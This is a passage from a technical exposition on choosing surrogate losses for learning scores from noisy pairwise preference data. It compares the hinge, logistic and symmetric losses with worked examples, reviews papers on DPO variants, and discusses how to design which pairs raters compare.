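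Third, average over questions. Write R for the misclassification risk and R* for the noise floor, and use the same notation with a subscript for the surrogate risks. The hinge loss gives

R − R* ≤ R_hinge − R*_hinge.

For the logistic loss the average involves squares, and since the average of a square is at least the square of the average,

R − R* ≤ √(2(R_logistic − R*_logistic)).

*Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) derived constants that give both inequalities. Bartlett and colleagues extended the method to any loss and proved that the conversions it produces are the best possible without assumptions about the data.

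If the excess surrogate risk is 0.02, the error rate is at most 2 percentage points above the noise floor with the hinge loss, and at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 points, above it with the logistic loss. The excess logistic risk would have to fall to 0.0002 to guarantee 2 points.

The 20-point figure is nearly attainable, but only when every question is close. If raters split 60/40 on every question and a model puts every gap slightly on the wrong side of zero, it errs 60% of the time, 20 points more than necessary, with an excess logistic risk of only 0.0201. If raters instead split 95/5 on every question, each question on which the model favors the minority answer adds at least 0.495 in excess logistic loss. An average excess of 0.02 therefore allows such predictions on at most 4% of questions, which keeps the error rate within 3.6 points of the minimum. Zhang, as well as Bartlett and colleagues,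 prove sharper conversions for data in which near-even questions are rare.

These formulas favour the hinge loss when both losses have the same excess, such as 0.02, but the same answers need not bring both losses equally close to their minimum. Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014) raise this objection in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*. They rounded off the corner of the hinge loss by varying amounts and found that more rounding weakens the conversion to error rates but makes the loss easier to minimise and reduces the error from limited data. Some weakening is unavoidable, since Zhong (2025) proves in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that smooth losses of the signed gap generally have a square-root conversion when the excess is small.

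Both conversions also measure the excess relative to the best of all functions. The minimum R*_hinge assumes that a model can give each question any gap, regardless of the gaps it gives other questions. A model that scores items can't do this.

### Three items that the hinge loss can leave tied

Suppose raters rank three items in the order A, B, C. They see all three pairs equally often, and on every pair 40% of them choose the worse item. Taken alone, each pair has its lowest expected hinge loss at a score gap of exactly 1. But the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the three gaps can't all be 1.

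For a gap g between 0 and 1, the expected hinge loss on a pair is 0.6(1 − g) + 0.4(1 + g) = 1 − 0.2g. For g above 1, it is 0.4(1 + g). The table shows the total loss for four sets of scores.

| Scores of A, B, C | A and B | B and C | A and C | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 1, ½, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

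The lowest total is 2.6, and any scores that put A exactly 1 above C achieve it, provided B is no higher than A and no lower than C. An algorithm that minimises the hinge loss may therefore give A, B and C the scores 1, ½, 0, which order them correctly, or 1, 0, 0, which leave B and C tied. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the model errs on half of the questions comparing B and C, and its overall error rate is 43.3% instead of the attainable 40%.

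Minimising the logistic loss on the same answers gives A, B and C scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27, which puts them in the right order. The fitted probabilities are inaccurate because answers flipped at a constant rate do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The fitted model predicts that 57% of raters prefer A to B and 63% prefer A to C, but the true figure is 60% for both.

The tie is consistent with the conversion formula. If each pair could have its own gap, the total hinge loss would be 2.4, so the best score model has an average excess hinge loss of 0.2/3, or 0.067. The formula therefore allows up to 6.7 points of excess error, and the tied model has 3.3. The logistic formula allows almost as much, 6.6 points, but the logistic fit has no excess error. So we cannot tell from the conversion formulas alone which loss suits a score model.

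The tie becomes unavoidable if we change the example slightly, giving A, B and C Bradley-Terry strengths of 6, 4 and 3. A then beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 57% of the time and A beats C 67% of the time. The hinge loss is now minimised only by the scores 1, 0 and 0, apart from adding a constant to every score. Raters prefer B to C by four to three, but minimising the hinge loss gives the two items equal scores even with unlimited data. Minimising the logistic loss recovers the logarithms of the strengths exactly.

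The hinge loss does better when raters are more reliable. If every pair has the same flip rate e, moving C from level with B to one point below it lowers the expected loss on the pair B and C by 1 − 2e and raises it on the pair A and C by e, so the move is worthwhile when e is below one third. This threshold falls as the number of items grows. With ten items, widening the middle gap from 0 to 1 while the others stay at 1 lowers the expected loss by 1 − 2e on one pair and raises it by e on each of 24 others. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore no longer keeps all ten items a point apart once the flip rate passes 1 in 26, or about 4%. A single flip rate exaggerates the problem, since raters probably seldom mistake the worst of ten items for the best.

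Uematsu and Lee, in *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking*, prove a general version of this result. In bipartite ranking, every item belongs to one of two groups, such as relevant and irrelevant search results, and the learner wants scores that place the first group above the second. Each training pair contains one item drawn from each group. Pukdee and colleagues showed that Bradley-Terry is exact when pairs are drawn this way, with the relevant item as the chosen reply. Uematsu and Lee show that when the hinge minimiser on a discrete set of items is unique up to a constant, the scores of neighbouring items differ by 0 or 1. The minimiser never reverses two items, but it can tie items that it should separate.

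Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, also prove that the hinge loss can fail in bipartite ranking. They show that a convex loss that never increases orders the items correctly, given enough data, if it is differentiable everywhere and has a negative slope at zero. This covers the logistic loss, the exponential loss e^(−z) and the square of the hinge loss. The hinge loss's corner at 1 doesn't matter for a single question, where only the slope at zero counts, but it can cause ties when one set of scores has to serve many questions. Rounding off the corner, even slightly, restores the correct order, although the score differences that replace the ties shrink towards zero as the rounding gets finer. The hinge loss does not have this problem when there is no noise, meaning that each item belongs to one group with certainty. Gao and Zhou show that the excess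 error is then at most the excess hinge risk, even for score models.

The same problem can arise with triplets. For a fixed reference item h, each gap is the difference between two squared distances from h, so the gaps among three candidates add up as they do for scores. If raters often confuse the candidates, a hinge fit can therefore place two of them at the same distance from h.

These results describe the minimiser when data are unlimited and the scores are unrestricted. Real fits add regularisation, features and sampling error, any of which may break a tie or hide it. When the scores are restricted, convex losses, including the logistic, can also go wrong in ways these theorems don't cover. Zhang remarked in 2004 that logistic regression had shown no practical advantage in classification accuracy over the support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss. But a classifier handles one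 item at a time, so it does not have to fit gaps that add up.

### What the logistic loss adds

The logistic loss also estimates probabilities. Its best gap on a question is the log odds, so a developer can apply the logistic function to a fitted gap to estimate the share of raters who would agree. The best hinge gap is 1 whenever η is above ½, whether raters split 55/45 or 95/5. Zhang concludes that a hinge model gives no reliable information about probabilities unless the answers are nearly free of noise. Hinge gaps do vary in score models, but partly because the gaps must add up, as the three items show, so the variation cannot be read as confidence.

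Zhang also bounds the error in the logistic model's probabilities. The excess logistic risk is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, which is at least twice their mean squared difference. An excess of 0.02 therefore limits the root-mean-square error in the probabilities to 10 percentage points. This is quite a useful guarantee, although the same excess gave only a weak one about the error rate.

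Log odds suit score models because, under Bradley-Terry, they add along a chain of items just as score differences do. Uematsu and Lee prove that, for smooth and strictly decreasing convex losses that meet one further technical condition, the best gap for each pair is a difference of scores only if

φ′(−s)/φ′(s) = e^(s/α)

for some positive constant α. The logistic loss satisfies this with α = 1 and the exponential loss with α = ½. For either loss, a score model can reach the unrestricted minimum when Bradley-Terry holds, and the conversion formulas then apply with nothing added. The squared hinge loss does not satisfy the condition. It still puts items in the right order, but its gaps cannot be turned into pair probabilities by a fixed formula.

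Several losses share these properties, so the choice also depends on how heavily each one penalizes a careless answer. Suppose a model scores ramen 5 points above pizza and a rater clicks on pizza by mistake. The hinge loss on that answer is 6 and the logistic loss is 5.01, but the exponential loss is 148, so a few such mistakes can dominate an exponential fit.

| Loss | Best gap at 75/25 | Lowest risk at 75/25 | Largest excess error if excess risk is 0.02 | Can tie items that raters rank differently (bipartite ranking) |
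|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0.50 | 2 points | Yes |
| Squared hinge | 0.50 | 0.75 | 14 points | No |
| Logistic | 1.10 | 0.56 | 20 points | No |
| Exponential | 0.55 | 0.87 | 20 points | No |

The logistic loss also has a weakness when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Zhang illustrates it with a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time and two models that put the probability of heads at 100% and 10%. The first model is far better for most purposes, but a single tail gives it an infinite logistic loss, so the second has the lower loss. Similarly, with comparisons, fitting a nearly unanimous preference requires a very large gap. The squared hinge loss avoids this because its best gap never needs to exceed 1.

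The logistic loss is probably the best default for fitting scores to noisy pairs, since it avoids the ties and gives probabilities. The hinge loss is still reasonable when raters rarely make mistakes and only the predicted answer matters.

### How to read a generalisation theorem

Papers on learning from comparisons usually state their main guarantee in terms of the surrogate loss. Let G be the class of models under consideration, ĝ the model in G that minimises the average loss on n answers, and R_φ the expected surrogate loss on new ones. A typical theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

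R_φ(ĝ) − min over G of R_φ(g) ≤ ε(n, δ),

where ε shrinks as n grows, often in proportion to 1/√n. It is tempting to conclude that the error rate of ĝ comes within ε of the best error rate in G. The theorem does not imply this. In the first three-item example, the scores 1, 0, 0 minimise the hinge loss exactly, so the left-hand side is zero. Yet their error rate is 43.3%, and another model in the same class, with scores 2, 1, 0, has an error rate of 40%.

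Getting from the theorem to an error rate takes one more quantity, the distance between the best surrogate risk in the class and the best of all functions. For the hinge loss the chain is

R(ĝ) − R* ≤ ε(n, δ) + (min over G of R_hinge(g) − R*_hinge).

For the logistic loss, the right-hand side becomes the square root of twice the corresponding sum. If the optimiser stops before reaching the minimum, the sum also includes how far the loss remains above that minimum. More data shrinks ε but leaves the term in brackets unchanged. That term is 0.067 in the three-item example, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, would call it a minimizability gap. It is the difference between the lowest risk one model can reach over all questions and the average of the lowest risks on each question separately.

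Suppose a theorem for the logistic loss gives ε = 0.02, and the best function in the class has an expected loss 0.03 above the minimum over all functions. The error rate is then guaranteed to be within √(2 × 0.05), or 32 percentage points, of the noise floor. Unlimited data would only reduce this to √(2 × 0.03), or 24 points. For the hinge loss, the same two numbers would give 5 points, falling to 3 with unlimited data. The gap between the class and the best of all functions is usually unknown, because computing it requires the true probabilities, and many papers assume it is zero.

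Even when the class term is zero, the square root in the logistic loss's guarantee makes it improve more slowly. If ε shrinks like 1/√n, halving the guaranteed excess error takes 4 times as many answers with the hinge loss and 16 times as many with the logistic loss. Sharper analyses can give better guarantees when close questions are rare or the loss curves strongly enough.

Ko, Suh and Huo (2023), in *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers*, bound the classification error of neural networks trained with the logistic loss on ordinary two-class problems. They define the excess over all functions and the excess within the class separately, then control the class term by assuming that neural networks can approximate the true probabilities well. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess error over all functions shrinks like n^(−1/6) with no restriction on close questions,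 and the rate approaches n^(−1/3) as close questions become rarer. Halving this excess error takes between 8 and 64 times as much data. They also prove that no method could do substantially better under the same assumptions.

Theorems of this kind are most useful before training, for planning how much data to collect and seeing what that amount depends on. After training, a developer can estimate the model's error rate by counting its mistakes on fresh questions. With a thousand independent answers, the estimate of an error rate near 25% is accurate to within about 3 points, whichever loss was used in training.

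## Where convex losses rank wrongly, and the repairs

The hinge loss can leave two items tied when raters prefer one of them. Convex losses, including the logistic loss, can even put items in the wrong order. More data doesn't help in such cases, because the model with the wrong order has the lowest expected loss in its class.

### A few large gaps that outweigh many small ones

Suppose an item's score is a weight w times one feature. In 90% of comparisons, the two items differ by 0.05 on this feature, and the rater picks the item with the higher value. In the other 10%, they differ by 1, and the rater picks the item with the lower value. Any positive weight then predicts 90% of the answers correctly, and any negative weight predicts 10%.

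The signed gap is 0.05w in the common comparisons and −w in the rare ones, so the expected hinge loss is

0.9·max(0, 1 − 0.05w) + 0.1·max(0, 1 + w).

Raising w slightly above zero lowers the first term at a rate of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 but raises the second at a rate of 0.1. The expected loss is therefore lowest at a negative weight, w = −1, where it equals 0.945. At that weight the model errs 90% of the time. A weight of 20 would give every common comparison a signed gap of 1, but its expected loss is 2.1.

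*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) uses this construction to show that every convex loss can rank wrongly. For any calibrated convex loss, the sign of the fitted weight depends only on the slope at w = 0, so it reverses at the same point for the hinge, logistic and exponential losses. With a difference of 0.05 in the common comparisons, the sign reverses once more than 4.8% of answers are wrong at a difference of 1. Smaller common differences lower this threshold.

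Calibration doesn't prevent this because it concerns models that can give each question any gap, and a model with a single weight can't. The rare answers need not be careless. If the feature is length in thousands of words, raters may like a reply that is fifty words longer and dislike one that is a thousand words longer. One repair is a richer model, such as a score that rises and then falls with length, which might fit both kinds of answer.

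The hinge loss does come with a guarantee if some model gets nearly every answer right by a clear gap. Scale the features so that no difference between two items is longer than 1. Suppose that a model whose weight vector has length at most B has a signed gap of at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of answers. Its signed gap is never below −B, so its hinge loss is at most B + 1 on the exceptions and zero elsewhere, which averages at most (B + 1)ν. The fitted model has no higher a hinge loss than this, and the hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss. The fitted model therefore errs on at most a fraction

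(B + 1)ν

of the answers. In the example B is 20 and ν is 10%, so the bound is 210% and useless. If only 1% of answers were wrong, it would promise an error rate of at most 21%, although the hinge fit would actually err just 1% of the time.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that no convex loss can have a worst case below half of this bound, until the bound reaches 100%. Some losses are much worse. For the squared hinge loss, the worst case grows at least as fast as B², though their bounds show it to be worse than the hinge only when B is above about 130. For the exponential loss, the worst case grows at least exponentially in B. With B = 20, wrong answers to about three questions in a billion can be enough to give an exponential fit an error rate of 12.5%. Their lower bound for the logistic loss grows at the same rate as the hinge's.

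Random flips can cause similar trouble, even though the more common answer to every question stays correct. Imagine four equally common questions about items with two features, where the first item is always better:

| Question | Lead on feature 1 | Lead on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Scoring items by feature 1 alone answers all four questions correctly. But if raters flip 10% of their answers at random, the logistic loss is lowest with weights of about 2.9 and 3.5, and the model gets questions 2 and 3 wrong. A much larger first weight would add a large loss whenever a rater flips question 1. With the first weight held near 3, raising the second reduces the loss on question 4 by more than it increases the loss on questions 2 and 3.

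Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, prove that an example like this exists for every flip rate between 0 and ½. Their theorem covers every convex loss that is smooth, never increases, has a negative slope at zero and falls towards zero for large signed gaps. It doesn't cover the hinge loss, which has a corner and so isn't smooth. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the total size of the weights helps.

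*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) describes an experiment on a related problem with 21 features. After 100 rounds of LogitBoost, an algorithm that minimises the logistic loss, the mislabelled examples that should have been easy strongly influenced the fit, while each hard example had little influence.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, reply by blaming the linear model rather than the loss. Long and Servedio had given a similar explanation for why their theorem doesn't contradict earlier consistency results. A model that could set each question's gap freely would give all four questions the same modest gap, about 2.2 at a flip rate of 10%, and every flipped answer would then add the same loss. A developer who suspects this problem can therefore try a more flexible model first, though it may also memorise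 the flipped answers.

### Groups of raters who disagree

A model with a free score for every item can still produce an order that most raters reject. Suppose that 55% of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. All raters see the three pairs equally often and never make a mistake.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
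| A and B | 55% | 37% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |
| A and C | 55% | 73% |

The fitted scores are about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first even though most raters prefer A to B. It gets 55% of comparisons between A and B wrong, 45% of those between A and C, and none of those between B and C, for an average of 33.3%. The order A, B, C would lower the average to 30%. The hinge loss gives A and B equal scores, and breaking the tie with a coin toss gives an average error of 31.7%.

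To see why B comes first, set the slope of the average logistic loss to zero. For each item i this gives

Σ_j σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j P(i beats j),

so the fitted model predicts exactly as many wins for each item as the item actually gets. When raters see every pair equally often, items with more wins must have higher scores. A wins 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 comparisons on average against the other two, B wins 0.45 + 1 = 1.45 and C wins 0.45. These totals are the Borda count, a voting rule in which each ballot gives an item one point for every item ranked below it.

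The ranking also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compare B with C less than one eighth as often as each of the other pairs, B's unanimous wins over C count for less, and the Bradley-Terry fit puts A first.

Which order is right depends on what the scores are for. A model meant to predict the next answer should use A, B, C, which makes the fewest errors. If the aim is to choose one reply for everybody, there is a reasonable case for B, because nobody ranks it last and 45% of raters rank A last. B also satisfies raters more on average if each step in the ranking matters equally to every rater. But rankings don't record how strongly raters hold their preferences, and the 55% might care much more than the 45%.

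Supporters of A can answer that it beats each alternative by a majority, and that B wins only because C is on the list. A developer could likewise change which of two good replies wins by adding a weak third one, which seems a bad property for a training method.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues about scores that are weighted sums of features. Fitting such scores with any of a broad family of convex losses, including the logistic, can violate even a unanimous preference. In their construction, two nearly identical replies, c and c′, have features (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.02). Some raters value the two features equally, and the others dislike the first and ignore the second, so every rater prefers c′. The construction also includes four other replies, whose features differ by much more.

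If 60% of raters value both features, the logistic fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight near zero. It therefore ranks c above c′, although every rater prefers c′. The large differences among the other replies determine the weights, much as the few large gaps did in the earlier example.

Ge and colleagues propose to rank items by how many others they beat by a majority, while respecting every unanimous preference and allowing only orders that some set of weights can produce. In the example with three replies, this gives A, B, C. Nash learning from human feedback instead drops the scores and looks for the replies that do best in head-to-head contests, so here it always chooses A. Rawat also reports a proof by Gölz and colleagues that using a single Bradley-Terry model for differing users unavoidably reduces welfare, and that Nash learning has the best possible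 worst-case guarantee. These methods aggregate preferences in a more principled way, but they cannot recover how strongly each group feels from comparisons alone.

### Pairs whose gaps the model class keeps small

Some replies are so alike that a model may be unable to score them far apart. Mohri and Zhong (2026) base a broad criticism of the usual losses on this observation in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that for neural networks, getting close to the lowest possible logistic loss guarantees nothing about how well a model ranks.

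Mohri and Zhong's theorem concerns guarantees that compare a model with the best its own class can do on each question. Under such a guarantee, a model whose average surrogate loss is within t of that best has an error rate within Γ(t) of the best attainable error rate. To be useful, Γ(t) should shrink to zero along with t. They prove that if Γ is continuous at zero and never decreases, and the guarantee holds for every distribution of questions, then Γ(t) is at least 1 for every t, so the guarantee never rules out an error rate of 100%.

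The theorem places three conditions on the class. It must be able to rank any given pair either way, it must include the model that scores everything zero, and for every ε > 0 there must be some pair on which no model's gap reaches ε. The proof needs only one pair. If every gap on that pair is smaller than 0.01 and all raters prefer the second reply, the model that scores everything zero still produces a tie. The paper counts a tie as a prediction for the first reply, so this model errs 100% of the time. Yet its logistic loss is 0.693, which is within 0.005 of the best loss because no model in the class can get below 0.688. Pairs with smaller gaps make this difference arbitrarily small.

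The tie shortens the proof, but the result doesn't depend on it. The class also contains a model that scores the first reply slightly higher. That model is wrong however one counts ties, and its logistic loss is within 0.01 of the best.

The result depends on being free to choose the distribution. Every question in the proof is about the same pair, and each smaller difference in loss requires a new pair. If such pairs make up 2% of real questions, getting all of them wrong adds at most two percentage points to the error rate. The model with exactly the lowest loss ranks the replies correctly even on the proof's pair, so the theorem is about models that come close to the minimum without reaching it. The theorem is also consistent with the conversion formulas, which measure excess loss against the best of all functions. By that measure, the tied model's excess logistic loss is 0.693, not 0.005.

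For a fixed dataset, a low enough loss guarantees the right order. The logistic loss is at least ln 2 on any answer the model gets wrong or scores as a tie, so if the average over n answers is below (ln 2)/n, the model gets all of them right. For 20,000 answers this means an average below 0.000035, which is only possible if the answers don't contradict each other. Mohri and Zhong similarly prove that, on a finite set of noise-free comparisons that the model can rank correctly, driving the logistic loss to zero also brings the ranking error to zero, provided that the model can scale up its scores without limit.

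The negative theorem doesn't cover a class that can rank every pair either way and scale its scores without limit. Such a class can make the gap on any pair arbitrarily large, so it fails the theorem's condition about small gaps. The theorem applies only to networks whose scores are limited, for example by restrictions on their weights. Mohri and Zhong point out that fine-tuning only a small number of parameters imposes such a limit in practice.

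The proposed remedy demands a margin γ by replacing the loss φ(z) with φ(z − γ). A wrong answer then has a loss of at least φ(−γ), so the error rate is at most the average shifted loss divided by φ(−γ). This bound is useful if the model can reach the margin. The model cannot reach it on the pair in the proof, and with γ = 1 the bound contains an extra term of 0.99 that training cannot remove. A margin may therefore help on pairs that the model can separate, but not on the pair that caused the problem.

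A margin also changes how the gaps relate to rater agreement. When raters split 75/25, a margin of 1 raises the gap that minimizes the logistic loss from 1.10 to 1.78. Without a margin, a gap of 1.78 would mean that 86% of raters agree.

Mohri and Zhong argue that a fixed margin forces a model to create artificial differences between near-synonyms, so they scale the margin to how different the two replies are. Their method, SA-DPO, applies this to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a reply in proportion to the logarithm of how much more likely the trained chatbot is to write it than the original chatbot was. SA-DPO subtracts a margin proportional to the distance between numerical representations of the two replies.

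They compared SA-DPO with plain DPO and with SimPO, which uses a fixed margin. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot replies with AI feedback, SA-DPO ranked 79.0% of the clearly different test pairs correctly, against 78.0% for SimPO and 76.6% for DPO. On the most ambiguous fifth of the pairs, SA-DPO ranked 70.0% correctly, SimPO 65.0% and DPO 59.0%. With a second language model trained on another dataset, SA-DPO beat SimPO by about one point and DPO by about two. In that experiment they set SA-DPO's average margin equal to SimPO's, so the gain over SimPO is reasonable evidence for scaling the margin.

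They also generated replies to 200 new prompts and had an automatic judge, PairRM, compare them. SA-DPO won 58.5% of the comparisons with plain DPO. With 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 65%, so the improvement is probably real but modest. They didn't compare SA-DPO with SimPO in this way, so the win rate doesn't show whether the scaling matters or whether any margin would have done as well.

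A smaller experiment, on 100 pairs of nearly identical texts, is harder to interpret. DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17, while SA-DPO reached 0.003. But a loss of 0.17 corresponds to a signed gap of about 1.7, which still favors the preferred text. The scaled margin was meant to separate near-synonyms less, yet SA-DPO ended with a gap of about 6.3, so it separated them more than plain DPO, which has no margin to relax.

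In the other experiment, on HH-RLHF with a fixed margin of 1, accuracy was 71.6% with the logistic loss and 99.7% with the cubed hinge loss. Human answers are too noisy for 99.7% to be plausible on new questions, so the model trained with the cubed hinge loss had probably memorised its training data. Mohri and Zhong recommend such steep losses for models whose scores have a limited range, but that advice conflicts with the evidence on large wrong gaps. A careless answer with a signed gap of −5 has a logistic loss of 5.01 and a cubed hinge loss of 216.

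### Labels flipped at random

If raters flip answers at random, a developer can choose a loss for which the flips don't matter. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every z. One example is the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^z), which falls from 1 to 0 as the signed gap grows. Suppose that raters flip each answer with probability e. The expected loss on an answer whose signed gap was z before the flip is then

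(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eK.

Flips therefore multiply every model's expected loss by the same factor and add the same constant. If e is below ½, the model with the lowest expected loss on flipped answers also has the lowest expected loss on clean answers.

For the logistic loss, ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) rises from 1.39 at a gap of zero to 5.01 at a gap of 5, so flips add a penalty on large gaps. In the example with four questions, that penalty held the first weight down.

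Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, extend the argument to raters who err more in one direction. Swapping the two items in a pair changes the sign of a score difference and also the sign of the label, so the signed gap stays the same. A developer can therefore shuffle the order within every pair without changing any loss. In their example, the first item is truly better in 80% of pairs and raters never flip those answers, but they flip half of the others. The overall flip rate is

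0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

After shuffling, 10% of the labels are wrong in each direction.

This preserves the ranking of models only if the pairs in which the first item wins differ from those in which the second wins only in their order. That is plausible when the order is random and raters favour whichever reply they see first, but not when a rater favours the replies of one AI system, a case Nishimori and colleagues also mention. If that rater flips half of the answers in which the other system was better, those answers carry no information about which reply is better, and no loss can restore it.

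An alternative is to correct an ordinary loss for a known flip rate. The corrected loss is

ℓ_c(z) = [(1 − e)ℓ(z) − eℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e),

whose average over random flips is exactly ℓ(z). For the logistic loss it simplifies to ln(1 + e^(−z)) − ez/(1 − 2e). This is still convex, but it falls without limit as the signed gap grows, even for an answer that a rater flipped. With many answers to each question, the correct ones would outweigh the flipped ones. With a single answer per pair, a flexible model can keep lowering its loss by fitting the mistakes.

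Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was usually preferred. They flipped some labels and measured how often the trained model gave the larger digit the higher score. The ramp loss in the table is symmetric and falls linearly from 1 at a signed gap of −1 to 0 at a signed gap of 1. The unhinged loss, 1 − z, is the hinge loss without its floor at zero.

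| Labels flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Nishimori and colleagues' logistic and hinge models lost far more accuracy than the reward models in *Aligning to Illusions*, probably because they were trained for a hundred passes through the data, long enough to memorise flipped labels.

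They then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20,000 comparisons, and GPT-4o-mini judged how often its replies beat reference replies. On UltraFeedback without added flips, the win rate was 60.3% for DPO, 60.4% for the corrected loss and 63.3% for the sigmoid loss. With 30% of labels flipped, the rates were 57.0%, 56.6% and 62.8%. The corrected loss had no clear advantage over DPO, even though it used the true flip rate. On HH-RLHF the differences were smaller, and with 40% of labels flipped the sigmoid loss led DPO by 2.5 points.

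The main drawback of the sigmoid and ramp losses is that they are not convex, so training can stop at a poor solution. In the one-feature example, the expected sigmoid loss approaches 0.1 for large positive weights, and the model errs only 10% of the time. But at w = 0 the loss falls as w decreases, so an optimiser that starts there and takes small steps moves to about w = −1.9, where the loss is 0.48 and the model errs 90% of the time. To reach the better solution, it would have to move past w = 1.9, and the loss rises until that point.

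Symmetric losses also don't estimate how many raters agree. The expected sigmoid loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, whether raters split 75/25 or 55/45. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their method recovers the order of the scores but not their sizes. But it does follow majorities where Bradley-Terry did not. With the two groups of raters, the sigmoid loss approaches its minimum when the scores are far apart in the order A, B, C.

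The unhinged loss is both symmetric and convex. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) proposed it in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* as a way around the theorem about random flips. They also showed that a strong penalty on the squared size of the weights makes most standard convex losses behave like it, because the penalty keeps all gaps small and any smooth loss is nearly a straight line over a short range.

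The unhinged loss resists flips but can still be inaccurate. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a noise-free example in which a linear model could answer every question correctly but the unhinged fit gets half of them wrong. The fitted weights point in the direction of the average feature difference between the better and the worse item, so a few large differences can outweigh many small ones. In the one-feature example that average is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.055, so the unhinged loss reverses the order, as the hinge loss does.

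All these guarantees assume that the chance of a flip doesn't depend on what the items are. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) broke this assumption by adding comparisons in which the much longer or the more harmful reply had won. With 30% of the data favouring length, DPO with the corrected loss beat a baseline model's replies 57% of the time according to GPT-4, against 36% for plain DPO and 49% for the researchers' own method, which learns each bias from a separate set of examples. But the corrected loss produced replies averaging 450 tokens (word fragments), against 407 for plain DPO and 363 for the researchers' method, so it had not removed the bias towards length. With 15% of the data favouring harmful replies, the corrected loss produced a more harmful chatbot than plain DPO.

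## Deciding how many pairs to collect, and which

A better loss cannot make up for missing comparisons. The number of comparisons a developer needs depends on the size of the model and on which pairs the raters see, and a poor choice of pairs can multiply that number.

### One free score per item

Suppose each of m items has its own score, and raters give n independent answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model. (Pairs that share a prompt are often not independent, as a later section discusses.) The comparison graph has a node for every item and an edge between any two items that raters compared. If the graph is in two pieces, no number of answers about the same pairs can relate the scores in one piece to those in the other. Even if the graph is connected, the connections can be so weak that relating distant items takes a very large number of answers.

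The graph's Laplacian, an m × m matrix L, measures how strong the connections are. Its diagonal entry for item i is the share of all comparisons that include i. Its entry for items i and j is minus the share that set i against j. If v lists the errors in the fitted scores, then

vᵀLv = the average of (v_i − v_j)² over the n comparisons,

which is the mean squared error in the gaps that raters judged. Adding a constant to every score changes no gap, so the smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero. The second-smallest, λ₂, is the lowest value that vᵀLv can take when the errors average zero and their squares sum to 1. When λ₂ is small, the scores can be badly wrong even though almost every compared gap is about right.

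For maximum likelihood, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* bounds the expected total squared error in the scores by

C·m/(λ₂n).

It also proves that, once n is large enough, no method and no choice of pairs can get the worst-case error below a constant times m²/n. Comparing all pairs equally often gives λ₂ its largest possible value, 2/(m − 1), so that design is the best possible up to a constant factor. The constants depend on a cap on the scores, and without a cap the worst-case error is infinite.

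This example uses ten items of nearly equal quality and 900 answers. A pair with 100 answers has a standard error of 5 percentage points in its observed split. The logistic function has a slope of 0.25 near zero, so the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The table compares three ways to divide the 900 answers among pairs. In the chain, raters compare each item only with its neighbours. In the star, they compare one central item with each of the others.

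| Design | Pairs compared | Answers per pair | λ₂ | Standard error, compared pair | Standard error, worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 45 | 20 | 0.222 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Star | 9 | 100 | 0.111 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Chain | 9 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

All three designs are equally accurate on the pairs that raters compared. This agrees with another result in the paper, that the mean squared error in the compared gaps is of order m/n for every connected graph. The designs differ on the other pairs. The two ends of the chain are nine steps apart, so the errors of nine gaps combine to give a standard error of 0.2 × √9 = 0.6. With all pairs, the 20 direct answers alone would give a standard error of 0.45, but indirect comparisons through the other eight items reduce it to 0.2.

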